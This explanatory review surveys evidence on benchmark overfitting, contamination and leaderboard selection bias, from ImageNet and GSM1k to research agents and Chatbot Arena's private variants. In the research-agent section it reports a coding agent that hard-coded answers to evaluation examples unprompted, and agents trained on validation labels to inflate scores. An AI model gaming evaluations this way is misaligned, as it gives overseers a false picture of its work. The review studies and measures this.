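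*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to photographs that show objects from several categories, which are more common in the new test set. ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, so a model can be marked wrong for naming an object that is in the picture. Workers may also select these photographs less often, so the two explanations could overlap.

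### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST, a 1994 benchmark of handwritten digits, allows a cleaner comparison. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the rest went missing. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) recovered the other 50,000 from the government collection MNIST was drawn from. They adjusted their image processing until it reproduced the known MNIST digits almost exactly, then applied it to the missing ones.

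Error rates were slightly higher on the recovered digits, rising from 0.82% to 1.08% for LeNet-5, a neural network from the 1990s, and from 0.24% to 0.32% for the best model. The best model stayed first, and the models ranked in almost the same order as on the old test set.

The rise in error rates may be due to an easy original test set rather than overfitting. All the models were tested on the same 10,000 released digits, so if those digits happened to be easy, they would have lowered every model's old error rate. The digits were also not drawn fully at random, since nearly half came from only 48 writers.

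Yadav and Bottou think rankings stay reliable because researchers compare models on the same examples. Suppose two classifiers make 200 and 170 errors on 10,000 digits, including 40 that only the first makes and 10 that only the second makes. The second is then better with 95% confidence, even after allowing for 4,545 such comparisons. But allowing for only 50 tests, the 95% range for the first classifier's own error rate is 1.5% to 2.5%, which includes the second's 1.7%. This shows why rankings can stay reliable for much longer than scores, although the calculation assumes that researchers fixed all the comparisons in advance, so it does not fully cover adaptive reuse.

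### GSM1k: new school mathematics problems for language models

Unlike the ImageNet models, which mostly learned from a fixed set of training images, language models learn from huge amounts of web text, so contamination is a leading explanation when their scores fall on fresh questions.

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned a new counterpart, GSM1k. For each problem, a human writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a set number of steps to solve, without help from a language model. A second person then solved the problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. These checks and a quality audit reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375. The team removed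 another 170 so that the answers would be similar in size to those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

They then tested how well the two sets matched:

- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.
- In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones.
- Two language models whose training data predated GSM8K had similar scores on both sets.

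The matching is unusually careful, but the two sets of problems could still differ slightly in difficulty. With only 14 people, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.4 problems. The two language models solved so few problems of either kind that their scores are weak evidence.

The worst-affected models lost eight percentage points on GSM1k. For a model with 80% accuracy, the gap between the two sets has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance could explain a two-point drop but is very unlikely to explain an eight-point one. Almost every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading models of the time, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no drop, and some Claude models scored higher on GSM1k.

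On ImageNet, models with similar old scores lost similar amounts, but uneven drops like those on GSM1k can change a ranking. On a GSM8K leaderboard, a language model that scores 80% on GSM8K and 72% on GSM1k would rank above one that scores 76% on both, although it is worse at new problems. Zhang and colleagues also tested several little-known models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and many of them did substantially worse on GSM1k.

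Even the models with large drops in score had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 lost six points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model more than 25 times its size.

A model may have seen the old test even if its score does not drop on the new one. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company removed test questions from the training data of that model alone. They think it more likely that strong models learn to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones.

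To look for memorisation, they measured how probable each model found the text of the GSM8K test problems. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on. Models that found the problems more probable tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The paper's abstract gives this figure as the square of the correlation, but the main text gives it as the correlation itself, which would account for only about 13% of the variation in ranks.)

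Some models did not fit the pattern. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops but assigned fairly low probability to the test problems. Its developers had trained it with a reward model, which scores steps of reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this leaked information about the solutions. The Llemma models assigned high probability to the problems but had almost no drop, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K examples in the training data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that leaked questions are only part of the explanation. Developers may also train on very similar problems, or choose which version of a model to release by its benchmark score.

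### Fresh questions in 2025 and 2026

Newer models show a similar mixture. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used GSM1k to find out why SDAR-Chat, a family of general-purpose models, sometimes beat specialised reasoning models on GSM8K. SDAR-Chat scored two to seven points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and the largest drops are hard to explain by chance. However, Zhang and colleagues had promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, so it cannot serve as a fresh test indefinitely.

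Annual competitions supply new problems without anyone having to commission them. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school mathematics contest with 30 problems a year. It used human competitors' results to adjust for differences in difficulty between the years. A model's standing among people should have been about the same in both.

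Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 problems than this method predicts, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent contest whose problems are probably less common in training data.

Balunovic and colleagues regard this as strong evidence of contamination. The evidence is strong for QwQ-Preview-32B, because it stands out so clearly from other models tested on the same problems. It is weaker for the rest, since human results show only how hard the problems were for people, and 30 problems could happen to suit language models better in one year than the next. Similar versions of eight of the 30 new problems were also already online, so the new set was not entirely fresh.

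AIME scores can also drop because the new problems are harder. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that one model solved 58.5% of AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 36.7% of those from 2025, which appeared after its training data ended. The model finished its reasoning on 62.0% of the old problems and 36.7% of the new ones. When it finished, it was right 90.3% of the time on the old problems and every time on the new ones. The paper concludes that the new problems were probably harder.

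It also reports a trace of memorisation, because the model gave the right answer to 6.6% of the old problems on which it never finished reasoning, and to none of the new ones. But there were only 19 such new problems, and at the same 6.6% rate the model would get all of them wrong about 27% of the time.

Models can keep their ranking when a program writes the new questions. *YourBench* (2025) generated new versions of seven subjects from the general-knowledge test MMLU and ran eight models on them. The new questions were harder, but the models ranked in the same order by average score. Across all 56 pairs of model and subject, however, the rank correlation between old and new scores was only 0.30. This may be partly because some subjects became harder than others, but it suggests that average scores are more dependable than scores on individual subjects.

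Scores can also fall when researchers modify existing tasks instead of writing new ones. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested two models on 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and on altered versions with different requirements or starting code. Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0% but stayed ahead of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. These drops are about twice the largest one on GSM1k. They are consistent with overfitting to familiar tasks, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder, and the study did not include human checks like those Zhang and colleagues used.

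### Telling the causes apart

*Excess Separability* (2026) lists four possible reasons for a lower score on GSM1k: the model memorised GSM8K, the two sets were imperfectly matched, the new problems are harder in some unmeasured way, or the model learned the stylistic habits of the old problems. It proposes testing the match by checking whether a classifier can use superficial features to tell the two sets apart.

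A single model's drop cannot separate these causes, but a comparison of many models gives some clues:

| Cause | Which models should drop | Useful check | Main weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder new examples | All of them, including models older than the benchmark | Have people attempt both sets | Examples can be harder for models but not for people |
| Adaptive overfitting | Later models more than earlier ones | See whether gains shrink on the new examples | Misses a loss that is the same for every model |
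| Contamination | Those whose training data contained the test | See whether a model can reproduce test questions | A model may have seen questions that it cannot reproduce |

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* applied the last check to four base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. After answering a test question, some of them went on to write out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of the GSM8K test set this way, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8%. Because the method uses no new questions, a harder set of new questions could not explain this.

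The paper then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every reproduced question as wrong:

| Base model | Original average | Average with reproduced questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base falls from first place to last under this rule, but the rule assumes that it could not have solved any of the questions it reproduced. On GSM8K, the rule lowers its score from 91% to 17%. The model correctly answered about 86% of the GSM8K questions that it did not reproduce, though that figure may be too high because it may have trained on some of those questions as well. Its true ability probably lies between 17% and 86%, and a matched set of fresh problems would be the best way to measure it.

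## What controlled experiments show

Researchers who study competition records or rebuilt test sets have to infer afterwards how people used the test data. In an experiment, they can deliberately overfit some models to the test data, keep everything else the same, and measure how much the scores rise and whether the ranking changes.

### Tuning models on the test set

Fregonara and colleagues chose hyperparameters by test score, which textbooks forbid, and measured the effect on five datasets. Two were CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D, a small benchmark that replaces MNIST's handwritten digits with one-dimensional signals. The other three were language tasks from GLUE, which involve judging whether one text implies another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

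They put eight models through 30 runs on each dataset. Each run had four steps:

1. Draw a training set at random from the pool of examples, with replacement. This leaves out about 37% of the pool, which they split into a validation set and a test set of equal size.
2. Draw 30 random combinations of hyperparameters and train the model once with each.
3. Score all 30 versions on both the validation set and the test set.
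4. Find the version with the best validation score and the version with the best test score, and compare the two on the test set.

This required training 36,000 models. Both choices in step 4 come from the same 30 versions, so any difference between the two choices is due to the selection rule alone.

| Dataset | Test examples per run | Gain from test-tuning (points) | Run-to-run standard deviation (points) | Models overtaking a rival, one test-tuned | Models overtaking a rival, all test-tuned |
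|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 1.75 to 2.73 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.76 to 2.54 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MRPC | 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.21 to 1.41 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 0.76 to 0.97 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.21 to 0.29 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

In 35 of the 40 cases, the average gain was smaller than the standard deviation of a validation-tuned model's score between runs. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that the inflation is real but mild. The comparison with run-to-run variation is a little too reassuring, because averaging over runs reduces noise, which can push a score either way, but not the gain from test-tuning, which always pushes it up. Over 30 runs, a standard deviation of 2.3 points leaves an error of only about 0.4 points in the average.

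They also report significant overfitting in all 40 cases, but their design almost guarantees this. No version can have a higher test score than the best-scoring version in the same run, so the gain is never negative, and its size is more informative than its significance. The gain was exactly zero in many runs, including 48% of those on CIFAR-10 and 41% of those on MNIST-1D, nearly always because both rules picked the same version.

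Tuning on the test set did not lead to noticeably worse model choices on CIFAR-10. When Fregonara and colleagues scored the chosen models on the new CIFAR-10 images that Recht and colleagues collected, the validation-tuned models averaged 86.16% and the test-tuned ones 86.12%. The test-tuned models had lost the extra points they gained on the original test set.

Tuning on the test set changed the rankings much more when only one model was tuned this way than when all were. When each of the 40 models was tuned on the test set in turn, while its rivals kept their validation-tuned scores, 18 overtook at least one rival. When all 40 were tuned on the test set, only two did. Both had been within 0.3 points of the model they overtook, far less than the run-to-run noise, and the top model never changed. The order barely changed because every score rose by a similar amount.

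These rankings average 30 runs, whereas a leaderboard usually shows one score per model on one test set. Within a single run, tuning all eight models on the test set instead of the validation set reordered 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 possible pairs, depending on the dataset. Between two different runs that both used the validation set for tuning, 2.5 to 7.2 pairs changed order, so tuning on the test set affected the ranking less than random variation between runs did.

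The reassuring result about rankings also depends on equal tuning effort, since every model had exactly 30 settings to choose from. On a real leaderboard, one team may try ten settings and another a thousand, and some may not test-tune at all. Fregonara and colleagues cite an audit of the ADMET leaderboards, which rank models that predict drug properties. In that audit, a single deliberately test-tuned model reached the top ranks.

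The experiment has other limits:

- Random search picks its settings without looking at any scores. The experiment therefore measures selection bias, and says little about adaptive overfitting. Fregonara and colleagues accept that methods which learn from earlier scores could produce larger gains.
- Thirty settings is a small search. They tried 100 settings for one model and the gain stayed small, but they also enlarged its test set from 736 examples to 10,000, so this does not show what a larger search does on its own.
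- The CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for tuning to reorder them, so the evidence on rankings comes mostly from the other four datasets.
- All the tasks were classification of images, signals or text.

### When more tuning makes the model worse

Researchers who tune only on validation data can still overfit that data. Their final test score will be unbiased, but they may select a worse model than one they had earlier. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) call this overtuning in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*.

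A search for hyperparameters keeps whichever setting has had the lowest validation error so far. Suppose it keeps three settings in turn:

| Setting kept | Validation error | True error |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 21% |
| Second | 17% | 18% |
| Third | 16% | 19% |

Overtuning is the true error of the current setting minus the lowest true error of any setting the search has kept. Here it is one percentage point, because the search replaced a setting with 18% true error with one at 19%. Relative overtuning is overtuning divided by the largest improvement the search had achieved over its first setting. That improvement was three points, so the search lost a third of its progress. A value above one means that the final model is worse than the first.

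Schneider and colleagues distinguish overtuning from what they call meta-overfitting, the gap between the validation error and the true error of the chosen setting. In the example, this gap was already one point at the second setting, when the search had made no bad choice. A validation score can therefore be too good without causing a wrong choice of model.

To find out how common overtuning is, they reanalysed the records of seven large studies of hyperparameter search, using separate test data to estimate the true error. They left out the 38.5% of searches that never improved the test result by at least 0.001, on a scale where perfect accuracy is 1. Among the rest:

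- about 60% showed no overtuning
- about 70%, including those, lost less than a tenth of their best improvement
- about 10% ended with a setting worse than the first or default one

The last group makes up only about 6% of all the searches. The true share of harmful searches may be higher, because the calculation divides by improvement and so leaves out searches that only ever moved to worse settings. Rates also varied greatly between studies. One had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the searches had some and over 15% ended worse than they began.

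The most detailed of the seven studies covered ten datasets and varied the amount of data, the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the validation method. Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to its 14,400 random searches, each of which tried 500 settings. Using 5,000 examples instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of overtuning. Averaging over five rounds of five-fold cross-validation, instead of using a single validation split, cut the odds by nearly 40%. The odds were about five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method that combines many decision trees, as for a simple linear model. The odds rose as the search went on, then levelled off.

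The same study also tried Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to decide which setting to try next. The test-tuning experiment did not include this kind of search. Compared with random search, two versions of Bayesian optimisation made overtuning slightly more likely, but about a quarter smaller when it occurred. One version also found settings that did significantly better on new data. Using feedback did not make the final choice worse, at least in searches of up to 250 settings. Schneider and colleagues add that using feedback may slightly widen the gap between validation and true error, which would matter to anyone who reports the validation score as the result.

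Their main advice is to use cross-validation, repeated if possible, especially on small datasets. Stopping the search early helped only a little, and drawing a new validation split for each setting helped in some conditions but slightly increased overtuning overall. In an earlier study they cite, setting aside extra data just for the final choice made the chosen models worse because less data remained for the search.

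### Short descriptions and research agents

AI research agents can run the whole cycle of machine learning research by themselves, from writing and running training code to checking the score and deciding what to change. Unlike a human researcher, an agent can restart with no memory of its earlier work, so experimenters can control exactly what it knows about the validation data.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested an explanation for why benchmark reuse does so little harm. A researcher may see hundreds of scores, but the resulting method is often a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, a learning rate and a batch size. Such a list can hold little information about particular test examples. If this explanation is right, another researcher should be able to rebuild the model from a very brief description.

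Their eight tasks included predicting income from census data, modelling language, and classifying and generating images. All the agents were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus. In the first test, an exploring agent worked on a task for up to several hundred rounds and saw the validation score of each model it trained. Whenever it set a new record, a second agent read its logs and described the winning method in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third agent tried to rebuild the model from only this description and the training data.

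With 32 tokens, the rebuilt model came within 5% of the original's validation score, or beat it, at 38 of 41 records. The other three were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The exploring agents' validation scores stayed close to their scores on held-out data they never saw, so there was little overfitting.

The 5% margin is generous. It is relative, so at 94% accuracy it allows a loss of more than four points, larger than most of the inflation measured on image benchmarks. Bertran and colleagues also ran agents with a blank description, which averaged 91.1% on a movie-review task and 79.2% on the census task. The best models in the second test below reached about 94% and 82%, so an agent with no description would have passed on both tasks. A language-modelling example is more convincing. Its method had about 30 choices that differed from the defaults, and models rebuilt from a description of only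 16 tokens did as well as the original, while those rebuilt from eight tokens did clearly worse.

A short description also gives a mathematical guarantee about the accuracy of validation scores. If there are *M* possible descriptions, fixed before anyone draws the validation set, and each leads to one model, the bound for models fixed in advance applies with *M* in place of *k*, so with 95% confidence every validation score is accurate to within √( ln(40*M*) / (2*n*) ).

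For prompts, this guarantee is weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are so many possible 32-token prompts that the margin is about 20 points for 5,000 validation examples. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, since nearly all of those prompts would be nonsense. The guarantee also applies only to the rebuilt model, not the original.

### One bit per submission

In the second test, the exploring agent learned only whether each submitted model had beaten the best so far. Unlike the original Ladder, this version published no scores and required no minimum improvement.

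On held-out data for all eight tasks, agents with one-bit feedback did as well as or slightly better than agents that saw exact scores. This fits Blum and Hardt's suggestion that researchers may behave as if they were using a Ladder even when they can see every score, but it does not prove the suggestion, because an agent that can manage without exact scores may still use them when available.

One-bit feedback also gives a much stronger guarantee, because there are far fewer possible histories. Bertran and colleagues allowed at most 50 submissions and seven records. The first submission always counts as a record, so the history up to the *j*-th record depends only on which of the other 49 submissions set the remaining *j* − 1. For the seventh record, this gives:

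*M* = 49! / (6! × 43!) ≈ 14 million

The 5% chance of error was divided equally among the seven records. With 5,000 validation examples, the first record's score is accurate to within 2.4 points and the seventh's to within 4.7. With 95% confidence, all seven limits hold at once, however the agent uses the feedback.

A more precise formula for right-or-wrong answers narrowed the margins to between 0.6 and 2.5 points on the five classification tasks, some of which had more validation data. Validation and held-out scores actually differed by at most 1.9 points. On these tasks, the best models' margins did not overlap with those of some earlier models, which is strong evidence of real progress.

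The guarantee assumes that the agent has no information about the validation examples beyond the feedback. Bertran and colleagues warn that a language model may have memorised some of the examples during its original training. The agent also learned what works on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet partly from years of research that used their standard evaluation images. Bertran and colleagues split those same images in half to make the validation and held-out sets. Any overfitting in the earlier research would therefore raise the validation and held-out scores equally, and the gap between them would not reveal it.

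### Agents told to win at any cost

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make their agents overfit. They told the agents that their only objective was to maximise the validation score and gave them the validation examples with their labels. On five tasks, they also made the validation set smaller. For CIFAR-10, they cut it from 5,000 images to 200 and mislabelled some of the training and validation images.

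The agents soon began to train on the validation examples. For 38 of 102 records, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. These gaps disappeared when a new agent rebuilt the models from 128-token descriptions. The rebuilt model scored more than 5% worse than the original on the validation set in all 38 cases, but in only six of the other 64.

A failed rebuild is therefore a promising sign of overfitting, but this test was easy because the rebuilding agent had no validation data and could not have reproduced a method that depended on training on that data. The experiment also does not show whether compression would detect subtler overfitting, such as slowly tuning a model to exact scores.

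Training on the validation labels is contamination rather than adaptive overfitting through scores, and it can inflate scores far more than choosing between finished models does. When Fregonara and colleagues trained models on their test examples, accuracy rose to between 99% and 100%. Choosing the best of 30 settings by test score had achieved less than a tenth of that possible improvement.

### What decides the size of the effect

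The number of test examples has the clearest effect on the gain from test-tuning. Averaged over the eight models, this gain was between about half and one standard error of a test score on all five of Fregonara and colleagues' datasets. If the 30 settings had been equally good and their mistakes independent, the gain would have been about two standard errors. As a rough guide, a similar search would inflate the score of a model with 80% accuracy by 0.9 to 1.8 points on 500 examples, but by only 0.2 to 0.4 points on 10,000.

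In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the evaluation set. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that predicts forest type from map data. In the simplest version, the system kept the change that most improved the program's score on one fixed evaluation set. The researchers checked the results on 50,000 separate examples and repeated the experiment 30 times. Scores on the evaluation set overstated the final improvement by 0.43 points with 2,000 examples and by 0.15 points with 10,000.

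A larger evaluation set did much less to prevent useless changes. With 2,000 examples, 75 of about 390 accepted changes (19%) brought no real improvement, compared with 71 of about 426 (17%) with 10,000 examples. This is probably because the system accepted any gain, however small. The useless changes did little harm, since the program's true accuracy still rose by about seven points in both cases.

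The number of attempts can overstate how much a search overfits. Sun and colleagues' system could test up to 1,600 proposals on 2,000 examples. A majority-vote attack using 1,600 random answer sheets and their exact scores would inflate its result by about 26 points, about 60 times as much as the search did. The search used a language model to improve the program, not to recover the hidden labels, and the model's detailed feedback came from separate development data.

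Long searches can still go wrong if the scores are unreliable. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents from Meta on 30 past Kaggle competitions. When the agents scored their own models on validation splits they chose themselves, their average percentile on the competition leaderboards was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72 hours. When a separate program scored every model on the same hidden examples, the average percentile rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period.

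Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that lucky splits and faulty scoring, rather than overfitting to the data, had misled the earlier agents. As evidence, they report that choosing the final model on the examples used throughout the search worked almost as well as choosing it on fresh ones. They warn that overfitting may still appear when agents have more computing power.

The kind of feedback limits how much an agent can learn about the test examples. Sun and colleagues' own method reveals to the language model only which proposal, if any, the system accepted, and it requires stronger evidence as the search goes on. It accepted no useless changes, and true accuracy rose by as much as in the simplest version. Another strict statistical test also accepted no useless changes, but it blocked so many good ones that accuracy rose by only 2.35 points with 2,000 examples. Strict testing may therefore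 explain the absence of useless changes better than the limited feedback does.

Intent also matters, but an agent can cheat without being told to. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents the same task of finding Quran verses in speech transcripts. The agents could see their score and the correct answer for each mistake. One agent wrote general code in all three of its runs, while the other hard-coded answers to particular evaluation examples in all three of its runs. The instructions neither asked for this nor forbade it.

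Askarbekuly and colleagues then held back some of the data, stopped showing the correct answers, told the agents about the held-out data and isolated the runs from each other. Neither agent hard-coded answers this time. Because all four changes were made at once and each agent was run only three times, the experiment cannot show which change mattered most. The agent that had hard-coded answers was now slightly better than the other agent at finding and separating verses in the held-out transcripts, so its earlier hard-coding did not mean that it was unable to write general code.

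## What audits of standing leaderboards found

Researchers can measure a generalisation gap on Kaggle by comparing public and private scores. A standing leaderboard with public labels has only one set of scores, so researchers cannot tell from its records, even complete ones, how far those scores are inflated. Outsiders have to audit it in other ways, such as rerunning the leading models, submitting their own or probing models for memorised answers.

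Nobody appears to have measured overfitting on OpenML's benchmarking suites, and for many older datasets it would be hard to collect new examples from the same source.

OpenML's stored predictions would allow researchers to estimate selection bias by resampling, as Xu and colleagues did for SWE-bench Verified. Across 14 benchmarks, including that one, they estimated that the top score was between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high, and more than one point too high on seven. To check the method, they ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The winners' scores were off by an average of 2.38 points before correcting for the estimated bias and 0.73 points after.

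But resampling cannot detect a model that has adapted to the whole test set, because the model's advantage appears in every resample. Resampling also doesn't account for models that people tried but never uploaded.

### Chatbot Arena and its private variants

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site converts these "battles" into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength *s*. On the usual scale for such ratings, ignoring ties:

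probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((*s*_B − *s*_A)/400))

A 100-point lead means A should win about 64% of its battles with B, and a ten-point lead about 51%. Visitors keep writing new prompts, so there is no fixed list of questions to memorise.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could still influence their ratings. They combined records of two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025, recording how the models answered questions about their identity. Several companies were testing unreleased variants under false names. Meta tested 27, all shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, Google tested ten and the start-up Reka tested one. Meta had another 16 on a separate Arena leaderboard for image tasks. Singh and colleagues found no such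 variants from academic laboratories.

A company could see how each variant did and publish only the best result. Such selective publishing breaks the Bradley–Terry model's assumption that the recorded battles are a fair sample of each model's performance. A single variant's rating is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest of many ratings is probably too high, just as the top score among a hundred equally good models would be.

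Some of the gain may be real, however, because the variants differ in quality. Suppose their true strengths have a standard deviation of τ, each rating has a standard error of σ, and both follow normal distributions. Then:

expected gain from publishing the best of *N* = *c* × √(τ² + σ²)

Here *c* is 1.54 for ten variants, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50. The share of the gain that comes from luck is σ²/(τ² + σ²). If τ and σ are both ten points, the best of ten variants will be rated 22 points above the group's mean on average. Half of that gain is a real difference in quality and half is selection bias.

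Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from picking the best of a family of variants with an average rating of 1,200. Their paper reports conflicting gains, about 100 points for ten variants in the summary of findings and about 50 points for 20 in the main text. By the formula above, the ratings would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first figure and about 27 to produce the second. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily and that the result had nothing to do with real Arena data. This is a fair objection to the size of the gain. The simulation shows that picking the best variant raises the published rating, but it does not show by how much in practice.

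### Live tests and Arena's reply

Singh and colleagues also submitted their own models to the site:

| Models submitted | Higher rating | Lower rating | Other models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1,069 (+19/−23) | 1,052 (+21/−22) | 4 |
| Two variants of Aya-Vision-32B | 1,097 (+29/−25) | 1,059 (+18/−23) | 9 |

Arena replied that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so their ratings differ by no more than ordinary noise. This is true but does not answer the criticism, because a company that publishes the higher of two noisy ratings benefits from that noise. If the margins are 95% intervals, the 17-point difference between the copies is about 1.1 standard errors. The 38-point difference between the 32B variants is about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked them.

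Arena itself estimates that testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes. This is plausible for the part of the gain that comes from luck. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a rating has a standard error of about six points, so the highest-rated of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high.

Arena added that this bias soon disappears because the published model keeps collecting new votes. It promised that if a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 more votes had come in. But if the old votes stay in the calculation, the bias shrinks only in proportion to their share of the total. A bias of 11 points after 3,000 votes would still be 6.6 points after 5,000. That is small next to the simulated gains, but it could change the order of closely rated models.

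New votes do not remove the real part of the gain. Arena considers this a good thing, since it thinks a benchmark should help companies find their best models. This is reasonable if every company has the same opportunity and the chosen variant is the one that people can use. Llama 4 did not meet the second condition, because Arena ranked an experimental version, customised to appeal to human judges, that differed from the one Meta released for download. Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised (quoted in Willison, 2025).

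The two sides also disagree about whether access was equal. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena, and the paper discloses this. Arena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

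Arena also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that everyone may test multiple variants, and LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* now does so. The permission may therefore have existed all along, but a provider reading the earlier rules could easily have missed it.

Arena's rules, as updated on 30 April 2026, address the Llama 4 case most directly. A provider must confirm in writing that the model it tested is the one it will release. If Arena finds a difference, or if the model is not public within two weeks of the score's release, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can evaluate the model again. Scores are preliminary until the model is officially released. These rules ensure that a rating belongs to a model people can use, but they still allow a company to test several variants and publish the one whose score benefited most from luck.

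### Who gets the data from Arena

Developers with models on Arena also receive data, because users' prompts are sent to their servers. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. By their estimate, 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%.

Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard's data, not 8.8%. The 8.8% figure covers only one of the paper's two groups of open models. Together the two groups make up 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

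Arena also shows some models much more often than others. Google's and OpenAI's most frequently shown models each took part in 34% of battles on their busiest days, compared with 3.3% for Reka's. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing without any announcement, although the official list of retired models had only 47. Models that leave at different times may never face the same opponents or kinds of prompts, which makes their ratings harder to compare.

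To measure how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different shares of it. They tested the model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts that resembles Arena but uses a language model as the judge. The model won 23.5% of comparisons when the mixture contained no Arena data and 49.9% when it contained 70%. Its results on other tasks improved little.

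Arena responded that the experiment provides no evidence about Arena ratings because ArenaHard and Arena are different. That goes too far, because Singh and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation between the two. But a correlation across existing models does not guarantee that a model trained for one will gain as much on the other. The experiment shows that the data could give a company a substantial advantage on Arena-like prompts, but it is not evidence that any company has trained on the data.

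### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Readers of a leaderboard rarely know how many variants a company tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore ask how many hidden attempts it would take for a published lead to stop being good evidence that the company has a better model than its rival.

A single model needs a lead of 1.64 standard errors to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. If the company picked it from 27 variants, the safest correction raises the required lead to about 2.9. Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the true requirement is lower. In Yang and Chen's examples, 27 related variants are equivalent to 5 to 19 independent ones, so the required lead is about 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors.

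They applied the method to the first version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks. Only three of the 394 leads over the next model down passed the ordinary test, even with no allowance for hidden variants. The typical lead was 0.17 standard errors, so a model's exact position carried almost no information. This doesn't make the whole ranking meaningless, since neighbours are bound to be close in a list of 395 models.

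Some of the few leads that passed might fail once hidden variants are taken into account. The third-placed model's lead would fail if its developer had tried three or more variants. The leader was 2.61 standard errors ahead, but whether that is enough depends on how similar the hidden variants were, which outsiders cannot see.

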